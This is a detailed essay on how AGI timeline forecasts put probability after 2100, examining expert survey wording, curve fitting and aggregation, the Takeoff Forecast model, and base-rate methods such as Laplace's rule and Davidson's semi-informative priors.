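The institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast. Someone who reads only the heading will think that the typical expert gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2050, but the 50% applies only to the futures in which it arrives this century. A single person who held all the experts' median views would have this overall forecast:

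| Date | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The calculation is the same as in F(t) = (1 − n) · G(t), except that the 20% left out covers arrival after 2100 as well as "never". This person's overall median is the date when the middle column reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, the median is about 2058. The answer for the 90th percentile is "above 2100" and, as with other such answers, that percentile may not exist.

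The overall column shows what someone who gave the median answer to both questions would forecast, and the panel's real median for 2050 could be quite different. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, with a median of 80%. They put the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 90%, 50% and 20%, with a median of 50%. Multiplying the medians gives 40%.

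The right figure depends on which two answers each panelist gave. If the panelists who answered 95%, 80% and 30% to one question answered 90%, 20% and 50% to the other, their overall chances for 2050 are about 86%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%. If they had instead answered 50%, 90% and 20% to the other question, their overall chances would be about 48%, 72% and 6%, with a median of 48%. The published medians would be the same in both cases. The institute could get the right figure by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

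The institute's summary gives no reasons for the other 20%. Some of it must come from people who expect AGI after 2100 or never, but the definition allows for other cases. A company might build a system that qualifies and keep it for its own use. The system might cost six times as much as a human worker, or do worse than a very good professional in just one occupation. The panel might also fail to agree that a system qualifies when it does. In all these cases the panelist's forecast would count against "AGI before 2100" even though AI had transformed most office work decades earlier.

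An earlier survey also ran into trouble by asking about the panel's opinion. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But a forecaster who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 60%, even though they are 100% sure that most panelists will choose it. The institute revised its report after readers objected. The AGI question avoids that particular problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

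### A curve that seemed to reach zero

A forecast's upper bound can be "above 2100" even when its median is only three years away. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, estimated how quickly superintelligence would follow a superhuman coder. It assumed that the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and that nobody increased the computing power used for training after that. The median date for superintelligence was April 2028, and the 80% interval ran from June 2027 to ">2100".

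They drew the forecast as a density curve, with the probability per year on the vertical axis. The blog post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) praises the forecast's thoroughness, but its writer found this chart confusing. The legend put the 90th percentile after 2100, while the curve appeared to drop to zero around the start of 2032.

The chart and the legend are consistent, because a density curve that stays very low for decades can still cover a lot of probability. The forecast has 40 percentage points in the ten months between June 2027 and April 2028, a rate of 48 points a year. Suppose it has another 10 points spread over the 69 years from the start of 2032 to the end of 2100. That is about 0.14 points a year, more than 300 times lower. If the curve is 10 centimetres high in early 2028, it is then about 0.3 millimetres high from 2032 on, roughly the thickness of the line.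 More than 10% of the probability is after 2100, beyond the right-hand edge of the chart. A graph of the cumulative probability would have avoided the confusion, because it would have visibly levelled off below 90%.

Most of that late probability comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate for the last step to superintelligence. They divided the route into several steps and estimated how long each would take human researchers working without AI help. The last step runs from an AI that is vastly better than the best humans at AI research to one that is vastly better at every cognitive task. Their median for it was 95 years, and their 80% interval was 2.4 to 1,000,000 years.

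In the forecast, AI does this research instead of people. It works 250 times as fast as they would at the start of the step and 2,000 times as fast at the end, or about 600 times as fast on average. Research that would take humans 95 years, the median estimate, therefore takes AI two months, but research that would take humans a million years takes it almost 1,700 years. Superintelligence arrives after 2100 in any simulation in which the last step would take humans more than about 43,000 years.

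The million years comes from compounding a few guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that research gets harder, so that each equal improvement requires multiplying the total research done so far by the same factor. They started with ten years of accumulated research when AI matches an average researcher at a leading company. Their central guess was that matching the best researcher would take five more years, which raises the total from 10 to 15 years, a factor of 1.5.

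By their definition, the next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, to about 34 years. They guessed that the last gap is one and a half times as large as that one, so the total has to grow by the same factor three more times, to about 114 years, of which the last gap accounts for 80, close to the median of 95 in their simulations.

Replacing the five years with 25, the top of their 80% interval, raises the factor from 1.5 to 3.5. Because the factor applies again at every later step, the last gap then takes about 18,000 years. If that gap is also twice as large as they guessed, it takes nearly 800,000 years, though neither change is extreme by itself.

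Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the top of their interval was probably too high, though they could imagine progress slowing that much if it came only from better software. Their ">2100" therefore depends heavily on the assumption that computing power stops growing. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which replaced theirs, drops that assumption. In some of its simulations, AI's self-improvement tapers off, and superintelligence then requires more computing power.

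## How question wording and curve fitting move the late percentiles

The ">2100" in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast came from an assumption in a model. In a survey, a late date can also come from the question's wording or from the curve researchers fit to the answers. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016.

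### Asking for a year or for a probability

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these surveys. The survey went to 1,634 machine learning researchers, and 352 responded. Its main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The survey used two kinds of question about dates. Fixed-probability questions asked for the year by which an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Fixed-years questions asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 25 years should say so in reply to either kind. In practice, the wording affected the answers to every question about dates.

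*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents. A random half got fixed-probability questions, and the other half got fixed-years questions. The 50% date for HLMI was about 2040 (17 years away) in the first group and about 2057 (34 years away) in the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight.

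The raw answers show what happens at later dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answer to each question about HLMI:

| Fixed-probability question | Median answer | Fixed-years question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is it 10% likely? | in 5 years | How likely within 10 years? | 10% |
| When is it 50% likely? | in 20 years | How likely within 20 years? | 30% |
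| When is it 90% likely? | in 50 years | How likely within 40 years? | 50% |

Linear interpolation between the points stated in the fixed-probability answers gives a probability of about 23% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 77% within 40. The fixed-years answers are lower by 13, 20 and 27 percentage points, so the gap widens over longer periods.

Neither version asked about 2100, but another survey did. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports when AI researchers surveyed in 2024 expected an AI system with subjective experience to exist. This is a different milestone from AGI, but the survey used the same two kinds of question. The median answer was 2100 when respondents were asked for the year by which such a system was 90% likely. When they were asked how likely it was by 2100, the median answer was 70%. The probability left for after 2100 is therefore 10% in the first version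 and 30% in the second.

That survey asked separately for the probability that AI systems would *never* have subjective experience. The researchers' median answer was 10% and their mean was about 29%. Their mean probability of arrival by 2100 was 61%, which leaves 39 points for after 2100 or never. The mean for "never" makes up about three quarters of those 39 points.

Nobody knows which kind of question produces more accurate forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier forecasting research, so they averaged the two. This is reasonable, but the average could still be inaccurate.

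The wording has a large effect, even compared with differences between groups of people. In 2023, the change of question moved the expected date of HLMI by 17 years, while respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. Citation counts made no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring because less-cited researchers may be more likely to answer such surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences. The people who replied had less-cited work than those who didn't, and more of them worked in universities.

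### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asked some respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both definitions, it told respondents to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

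The two milestones sound nearly the same, but respondents put them decades apart:

| Survey taken in | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from Portfolio's account of the survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The survey had 1,580 respondents, and their answers were already more than 18 months old when it came out. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it uses to find respondents.

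The size of the gap is strange, and so is the order of the dates, since respondents put HLMI before FAOL. According to *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post by a former AI Impacts employee, Katja Grace meant "task" broadly enough to count a whole occupation as one complicated task. Machines that can do every task can then do every occupation, so HLMI can't arrive before FAOL.

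In these surveys, the choice of milestone affects the late dates more than almost anything else. In the 2023 results, the combined forecast for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, so a little over 20% of the probability falls after 2100. The forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They assigned the questions at random, so it can't come from differences between the two groups of people. They suggest several other explanations but don't test them.

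One possible explanation for the later FAOL dates is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a disaster would give later dates for FAOL. The former employee doubts this, because the typical respondent would have to expect something that set AI back by decades, and COVID didn't do that. Most people also probably didn't read the wording that closely.

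Respondents might also have ignored the instruction about feasibility when they saw the phrase "full automation of labor", and given the date by which machines would actually replace people. That would mean they expect employers to keep hiring humans for more than 50 years after machines can do everything better and more cheaply. Some may believe this, but it would be surprising if most did.

Another suggestion is that people think of occupations as including physical work and tasks as purely mental. The surveys contain some evidence against this. In 2023, before answering the FAOL question, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automatable. Computing and mathematics came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare had 56, and some of those answers may have been about manual skill, but no building or repair trade was in the top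 five.

The 2016 results are stronger evidence. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, but gave the automation of one occupation, AI researcher, a 50% chance only after 109 years. For North Americans, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Neither robotics nor the difficulty of automating *every* occupation can explain these gaps, because AI research is a single job and mostly desk work. The regional groups were small, since only 97 people answered the question about full automation that year, but the noise would have to be large to produce a 79-year gap.

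This fits the former employee's best guess that people imagine a "task" as something narrow and well specified. A job also involves vague responsibilities that nobody would put on a list of tasks. The earlier questions may have encouraged this reading. Before the HLMI question, many respondents had considered a few specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Those asked about FAOL had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers.

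The post suggests that researchers put both questions to the same people to see whether the gap remains. It also suggests using the existing data to check whether people who happened to see harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

Readers of the survey results mostly see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both.

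*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the gap but can make it look less odd than it is, because it describes HLMI in the 2023 survey as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is the older definition, from Müller and Bostrom's survey. It would be unsurprising for AI to match a typical person in most professions decades before it outperforms people in all occupations, but AI Impacts didn't use the older definition.

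### Drawing a curve through the answers

Each person in these surveys gave three points, each pairing a date with a probability. To combine answers to different questions, the researchers first had to fit a full curve to each person's points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at 0% today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time. They chose the pair that minimises the squared differences between the curve and the person's stated probabilities.

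The invented forecaster from the first section shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Suppose this person had given only the first two answers, 10% by the end of 2029 and 50% by the end of 2040. Counting from the end of 2026, these points are 3 and 14 years away. A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts, has the formula

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

It passes through both points if k is about 1.22 and λ is about 18.9 years. A lognormal curve assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its formula is

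F(t) = Φ(ln(t/14)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. It passes through both points if σ is about 1.20. A gamma curve can match them too.

| Curve through the same two points | 90th percentile | Probability left after 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 2064 | 0.5% |
| Gamma | 2066 | 1% |
| Lognormal | 2092 | 8% |

The curves give the same probability of AGI by 2029 and by 2040, but the lognormal leaves about 16 times as much probability after 2100 as the Weibull. They differ in the chance they imply of AGI arriving in a given year if it hasn't already. In 2100, that chance is almost 9% and still rising on the Weibull curve, about 7% and nearly level on the gamma curve, and 2% and falling on the lognormal. The forecaster gave neither these yearly chances nor a probability for after 2100.

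All three curves also give probabilities after 2100 that are far from the forecaster's 20%. Including the third answer, 80% by 2100, helps, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through three points. The best fit gives roughly 17% by 2029, 42% by 2040 and 84% by 2100, so it misses all three answers. It also puts the 90th percentile in the 2120s, a date the forecaster never gave and may not believe.

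The choice of curve affects the late percentiles more when all of a person's answers are about the near future. In 2023, the median answers to the fixed-years questions about FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, and the respondents gave no probabilities for dates after 2073. A Weibull curve through the last two of these points reaches 90% in about 2300, while a lognormal curve does so in about 3070.

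Published late percentiles can depend on the choice of curve. The 90% date of 2241 that Epoch AI lists for Holden Karnofsky comes from a gamma curve through two estimates. A Weibull curve through the same estimates gives about 2270, and a lognormal gives about 2340.

Adamczewski checked the gamma curves fitted to the 2023 answers and found that most fits were acceptable, but more than 15% were extremely poor. When a curve couldn't match all three points, it tended to match two and miss either the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent thought the event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5,000.

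*Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the question of why the researchers didn't use a curve with three adjustable numbers, which might fit exactly. Adamczewski did something similar when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every answer, and the combined forecast hardly changed. So the type of curve can greatly change one person's late percentiles but make little difference to an average over hundreds of people, at least at the dates he compared.

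### What happened to people who wrote "never"

Gamma, Weibull and lognormal curves all approach 100%, so fitting one means assuming that the respondent is certain the milestone will arrive eventually.

The fixed-probability questions in the 2023 survey asked for a number of years, but a few people typed "never" or "infinity" instead. Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100,000,000 years and found that the exact number didn't affect their analysis.

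The invented forecaster shows why it probably didn't. If this person answers 3 years for 10%, 14 years for 50% and "never" for 90%, any gamma curve that comes close to the first two answers will be at 100% long before 100 million years have passed. The best fit matches the first two points exactly and misses the third by ten percentage points. This is the gamma curve from the table above, which gives a 99% chance of AGI by 2100 and leaves 1% for later, even though the forecaster said the probability would never reach 90%.

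In the 2023 survey this mattered little, because very few people seem to have typed "never". Adamczewski's table of raw answers allows a rough count. About 860 people answered the fixed-probability questions about HLMI, so each "never" adds almost 120,000 years to the mean. The mean 90% date was 457,000 years away, which is what four such answers would produce. The mean was only 1,310 years away for the 50% date, so nobody can have typed "never" there. For FAOL, a similar calculation suggests that about four of 390 people typed "never" for the 90% date.

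That is about half a percent of respondents for HLMI and 1% for FAOL, compared with the 16.5% who ticked "never" for the 90% date in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Researchers may have become less sceptical in the ten years between the surveys, but the answer form is also a likely cause, because AI Impacts chose a harder milestone, which should have produced more "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box, while AI Impacts provided a space for a number, so people who doubted that the milestone would ever arrive may have typed a large one. At least 15% of respondents put the 90% date for FAOL 500 or more years away.

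The fixed-years questions can't record "never" at all, because they ask about the next 50 years at most.

The former AI Impacts employee concludes that the surveys weren't built to measure forecasts beyond 2100, and is comfortable rounding "AGI by 2116" to "maybe never". That rounding fairly reflects how little can be learned from the published date, but it somewhat overstates the respondents' doubt, since their median fixed-probability answers were 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL and 100 years for a 90% chance.

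### Averaging the curves

The last step is to combine the individual curves. AI Impacts takes the mean probability at each date, while Adamczewski tried the median.

The choice between the mean and the median makes a big difference at late dates because opinions about FAOL are divided. For 2080 and 2100, the 2023 respondents' curves form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. By 2500 most curves are close to 100%, but a substantial minority are well below it and lower the mean. The median doesn't depend on how low those curves are. If 60% of experts were certain of FAOL by some date and the other 40% were certain it would never happen, the mean would be 60% and the median 100%.

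Adamczewski also pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving each milestone equal weight, on the grounds that they are two wordings of one question. His results and those from the original method are:

| Milestone and method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

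(His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the original forecast for either milestone. The earlier date comes mainly from using the median, which discards most of the influence of the people with the latest dates. Pooling alone can't explain it, because a mean of the two sets of curves would fall between them. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and says he picked it because it gives the same answer whether one combines probabilities or years.

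He tried to avoid the problem with a different average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. It failed because so many curves were practically at 0% or 100%, and a single curve at exactly 0% can make the whole result zero.

### Reporting 20% and 80% dates

Adamczewski recommends that people stop summarising the survey with a single median year. His suggested short version is that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048, but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. His even shorter version is that it will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

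Two dates are better than one because they show that the typical expert is very unsure. They also avoid the 10th and 90th percentiles, where the gamma fits were worst. His own curves don't have that problem, but a 90% date would still be harder to defend because it depends more on whether respondents think AGI may never arrive.

Shortening the forecast to "between 2048 and 2103" leaves out too much, because that period contains only 60% of the probability. A reader given only those dates wouldn't know that the experts also see a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible before 2048. Nor would they know about the 20% left after 2103, some of which may mean "never".

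The two dates also describe the middle expert in a group that disagrees widely. The middle half of the experts' probabilities ran from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski includes these ranges in the longer summary he prefers. A quarter of the experts gave full automation at most a 25% chance of being feasible by 2103, so even their median dates are "above 2100".

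## Estimates from how long AI research has gone without success

A forecaster can assign substantial probability to AGI arriving after 2100 without having any opinion about today's AI. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. If nobody succeeds by the end of 2026, they will have been trying for 70 years. A forecaster could estimate the chance of success by 2100 from that record alone.

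### An even chance of lasting as long again

One participant in the 2020 LessWrong thread used the rule that anything already under way has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. AI research was 64 years old, so the median date for AGI was 64 years ahead, in 2084. The 25th and 75th percentiles were 21.3 and 192 years ahead.

These numbers come from a formula for the chance that something will last at least Y times its present age from now:

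1/(1 + Y)

Setting Y to 1/3 gives a 75% chance that AGI takes at least another 21.3 years, a third of 64, and a 25% chance that it arrives sooner. At the end of 2026, AI research is 70 years old and the end of 2100 is 74 years away, so the chance of no AGI by then is 70/(70 + 74), or 49%. The median is the end of 2096, 12 years later than it was six years earlier, and the 90th percentile is 2656.

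The rule comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who assumed that we are not observing at a special moment. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between the start and end of AI research, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) accepts this reasoning only for someone who doesn't know how long the thing has been going on. Once we know its age, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last, excluding durations shorter than its age. For example, Gott's rule gives a building that went up a month ago an even chance of being gone within another month, but most buildings stand for decades.

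To get Gott's answer from a known age, we have to assume that the chance of an effort lasting beyond a given time halves whenever that time doubles. Nothing about AI research obviously supports that assumption.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reached almost the same answer by a different method. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. For AGI, each year is a trial, and each year without AGI is a failure.

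Suppose every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and that at the start we consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally plausible. For a known *p*, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(N + 1). The chance of N + 1 failures is 1/(N + 2) by the same formula. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next year also fails:

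(N + 1)/(N + 2)

The chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(N + 2), or 1 in 72 for 2027. For AGI to arrive after 2100, the 70 failures so far must grow to 144, and the chance of that is (1/145)/(1/71) = 71/145, or 49% again.

The agreement between the two rules is less impressive than it looks, because Laplace's starting assumption amounts to the one behind Gott's rule. Under it, the chance of N failures is 1/(N + 1), which roughly halves when N doubles. Other ways of expressing ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use, puts more weight on values of *p* close to 0 or 1 and leaves about a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2100.

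In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson rejected Laplace's rule for AGI because, with no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, 1957, and a 91% chance within ten years. A trial could equally be a month instead of a year, which raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

The length of a trial hardly affects the forecast for 2100, since one-month trials still give a 49% probability that AGI will arrive after that date. But Davidson objected that the length matters so little only because the rule had already implied that AGI was nearly certain to arrive before now. He also thought this excessive early optimism still makes the estimated probability of AGI too high, even after decades of failures.

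In the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a reader defended Laplace's rule by pointing out that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic. Davidson agreed that this was some reason to start with a higher probability, but not one as high as 50%. Even in his list of the best examples of fast technological progress, success took more than 50 years on average, and the list left out projects that failed.

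### A lower chance for the first year

Davidson's alternative keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/m, where *m* depends on how hard comparable goals have been. After N failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + m). The chance that the next *k* years all fail is

(N + m − 1)/(N + m − 1 + k)

When *m* is 2, this is Laplace's rule. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes the same change for forecasts of nuclear war, basing the first-year chance on how often the two most powerful countries have started all-out wars with each other.

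AGI has no obvious equivalent, so Davidson looked at four groups of cases. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field has tried to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years. To allow for having picked successes, he settled on a conservative estimate of a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to a 1 in 300 chance in the first year.

The second group was technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counted two, farming and the Industrial Revolution. He assumed that such changes are more likely in years with faster technological progress, and concluded that the first-year chance should be below 1 in 130.

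Davidson also considered other major technologies that scientists are now trying to develop. If each had a high yearly chance of success, there would be far more breakthroughs than we see, which suggested a limit of about 1 in 100 a year. The last group was famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He had the best data for this group but thought it the least relevant.

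He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best single number. (Epoch AI's summary gives the first-year chance as 4%, but that is roughly the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1 in 300.)

At the end of 2026, N is 70 and *k* is 74, so a first-year chance of 1 in 300 leaves 369/443, or 83%, after 2100. The same formula gives the dates for other starting chances:

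| First-year chance | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Left after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2034 | 2097 | 2665 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 2045 | 2195 | 3547 | 70% |
| 1 in 300 | 2067 | 2395 | 5347 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2145 | 3095 | 11647 | 94% |

The estimate of a 90% chance of AGI by 5347 comes from a formula in which the yearly chance keeps shrinking for as long as AGI fails to arrive, so it shouldn't be taken seriously as a prediction about that century.

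The 83% comes mostly from the low chance Davidson started with. The 70 failures have lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. He therefore rejected the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. In his framework, a chance below about 5% by 2036 requires either the belief that AGI was already likely to take hundreds or thousands of years when research began, or evidence that the framework leaves out.

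The starting chance should be one that a sensible person could have chosen in 1956. Davidson chose his in about 2020 and admitted that knowing about the failures may have influenced him. If it did, he counted them twice, and his range is too pessimistic.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and machines than a year in the 1960s, so calendar years may be the wrong thing to count. Another user of the 2020 thread mentioned a version of the as-long-again rule that uses total researcher-years and gives an even chance that half the necessary work has been done.

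This change moves the median from 2096 to 2033 if the total grows by 11% a year, which doubles it in under seven years. Even if growth in the number of researchers slows to 4.3% a year after 2036, only about 1% of the probability falls after 2100. A forecast based only on the history of effort can therefore put either 49% or about 1% of the probability after 2100, depending on the unit used to measure effort.

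Davidson avoided this extreme by counting percentage increases in total researcher-years. In many fields the number of researchers has grown exponentially without speeding up progress, which suggests that each new advance takes more work than the last. He therefore assumed that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years was no more likely to produce AGI than going from 100 to 200.

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson treats 4% growth in the number of AI researchers as one calendar-year trial, because research fields typically grow by about 4% a year. His preferred source had AI papers growing by 11% a year, which makes almost three trials a year. This raised his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

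To measure trials by computing power, he used an OpenAI analysis of image classification, in which better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled over the same period. A 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treated 1% more researchers as equivalent to about 5% more computing power. He counted each 20% increase in computing power as one trial. Together with some estimates based on the human brain and evolution, this gave a 15% probability of AGI by 2036.

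He then combined the three ways of counting, giving each a starting weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He chose these weights by intuition, then adjusted them for the failure to develop AGI by 2020, reducing the weight of any way of counting that had made AGI likely by then.

| Davidson's combined estimate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
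| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The calendar version alone gave 18% by 2100, so accounting for growing inputs changed his forecast for 2100 much less than his forecast for 2036. He assumed that growth would slow after 2036, and the 20%, unlike the 18%, includes the chance that AGI is impossible.

Davidson's central forecast starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and that chance rises with every failure to build it. The forecast therefore has no 90% date, although Epoch AI lists the date as ">2100".

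How much the probability of "impossible" rises depends heavily on the first-year chance. If we start with 20% on "impossible" and the rest on Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure raise "impossible" to over 90%, because Laplace's rule makes a run of failures that long very unlikely. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 instead, "impossible" rises only to 29%. The lower first-year chance therefore leaves a higher chance of AGI by 2036, about 6% compared with under 2%.

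### When the trying started

The choice of 1956 is open to argument too. Davidson also considered 1945, when he dates the first digital computer, and about 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable for a very large project. Philosophers were trying to describe reasoning as a system of symbols by about 1650, and people have wanted to automate work for as long as there have been societies, which he dated to 5000 BC. Applied at the end of 2026, these starting points give the following probabilities for AGI arriving after 2100 or never:

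| Start | As-long-again rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 26% | 81% |
| 1956 | 49% | 83% |
| 1945 | 52% | 84% |
| 1650 | 84% | 90% |
| 5000 BC | 99% | 99% |

Davidson's version is much less sensitive to which start date is chosen within the last century, because a few dozen more years of failure make little difference if you already expected success to take centuries. The 99% figure for a 5000 BC start is misleading because it counts a year in the Bronze Age and 2026 as equal attempts at AGI.

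When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted for only about 140 to 220 modern years. With this weighting and a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, the probability that AGI arrives after 2100 is 87% to 89%.

A more basic objection is that the odds of success change from year to year. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1990, when researchers had better computers and more ideas to work with. Davidson tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, adjusting them to keep the chance of success in the first 100 years the same. The 4.2% chance by 2036 rose to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because these versions move probability from the earliest years to later ones. Davidson made no assumption about how many achievements are still missing, so someone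 who knew that several were might reasonably give a lower figure.

### Ignoring what AI can already do

All these estimates count 2021 to 2026 as six more years of failure, no different from six years in the 1970s. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports on the effort so far and whether AGI existed. He deliberately excluded the abilities of current systems, the speed of progress and the opinions of AI researchers. He warned that the results were therefore not all-things-considered forecasts, and that people who trust the excluded evidence should give the results less weight.

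In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. He found that also ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AGI, which he defines as AI that can match people at virtually every cognitive task at no greater cost, had not arrived by the end of 2025.

The omission probably now makes the near-term figures too low. As of the end of 2026, the calendar version with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036, while the Metaculus crowd in February gave it a 25% chance by 2029. Preferring the 2.6% means treating everything AI has learned to do since 1956 as almost no evidence about what it will do in the next ten years, though the crowd may well be too optimistic and it uses a different definition of AGI.

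Between 2022 and 2024, surveyed AI researchers moved their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 18 years earlier, whereas the median under the as-long-again rule keeps moving later until AGI arrives, regardless of what AI systems can do.

Davidson gave examples of forecasts that don't need his method, such as the release date of the next iPhone when Apple has announced it, or the number of transistors on a chip when that number has been growing steadily towards a known target. It is less clear whether AGI is a similar case, because METR's time horizons show how fast AI is improving on some tasks but not how much more it must improve to reach AGI.

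Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had tried to deal with this earlier by estimating when people would have a clear idea of how much progress was still needed, rather than when AGI would arrive, according to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That seems a better use for a method that assumes we don't know how much progress is needed, since the method stops applying once we do.

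### A starting point for other evidence

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, used Davidson's numbers to judge how strong the evidence for AI arriving this century needs to be. A claim that a startup will be the next Google needs very good evidence, because almost no startups become anything like Google. Karnofsky asked whether his own forecast needed similarly strong evidence.

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by the same years were 8%, 13% and 20%. Karnofsky called these "not much lower" and concluded that the burden of proof wasn't enormous. He disclosed that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder that had published Davidson's report, so his assessment was not independent.

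"Not much lower" understates the gap for 2060 and 2100. A 20% chance by 2100 is odds of 1 to 4, and a two-thirds chance is odds of 2 to 1, which is eight times higher. To move from the first to the second, Karnofsky needed evidence eight times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2100 as if it isn't. Starting from Davidson's low estimate of 5%, he would have needed evidence 38 times as likely, and from the high estimate of 35%, less than four times as likely.

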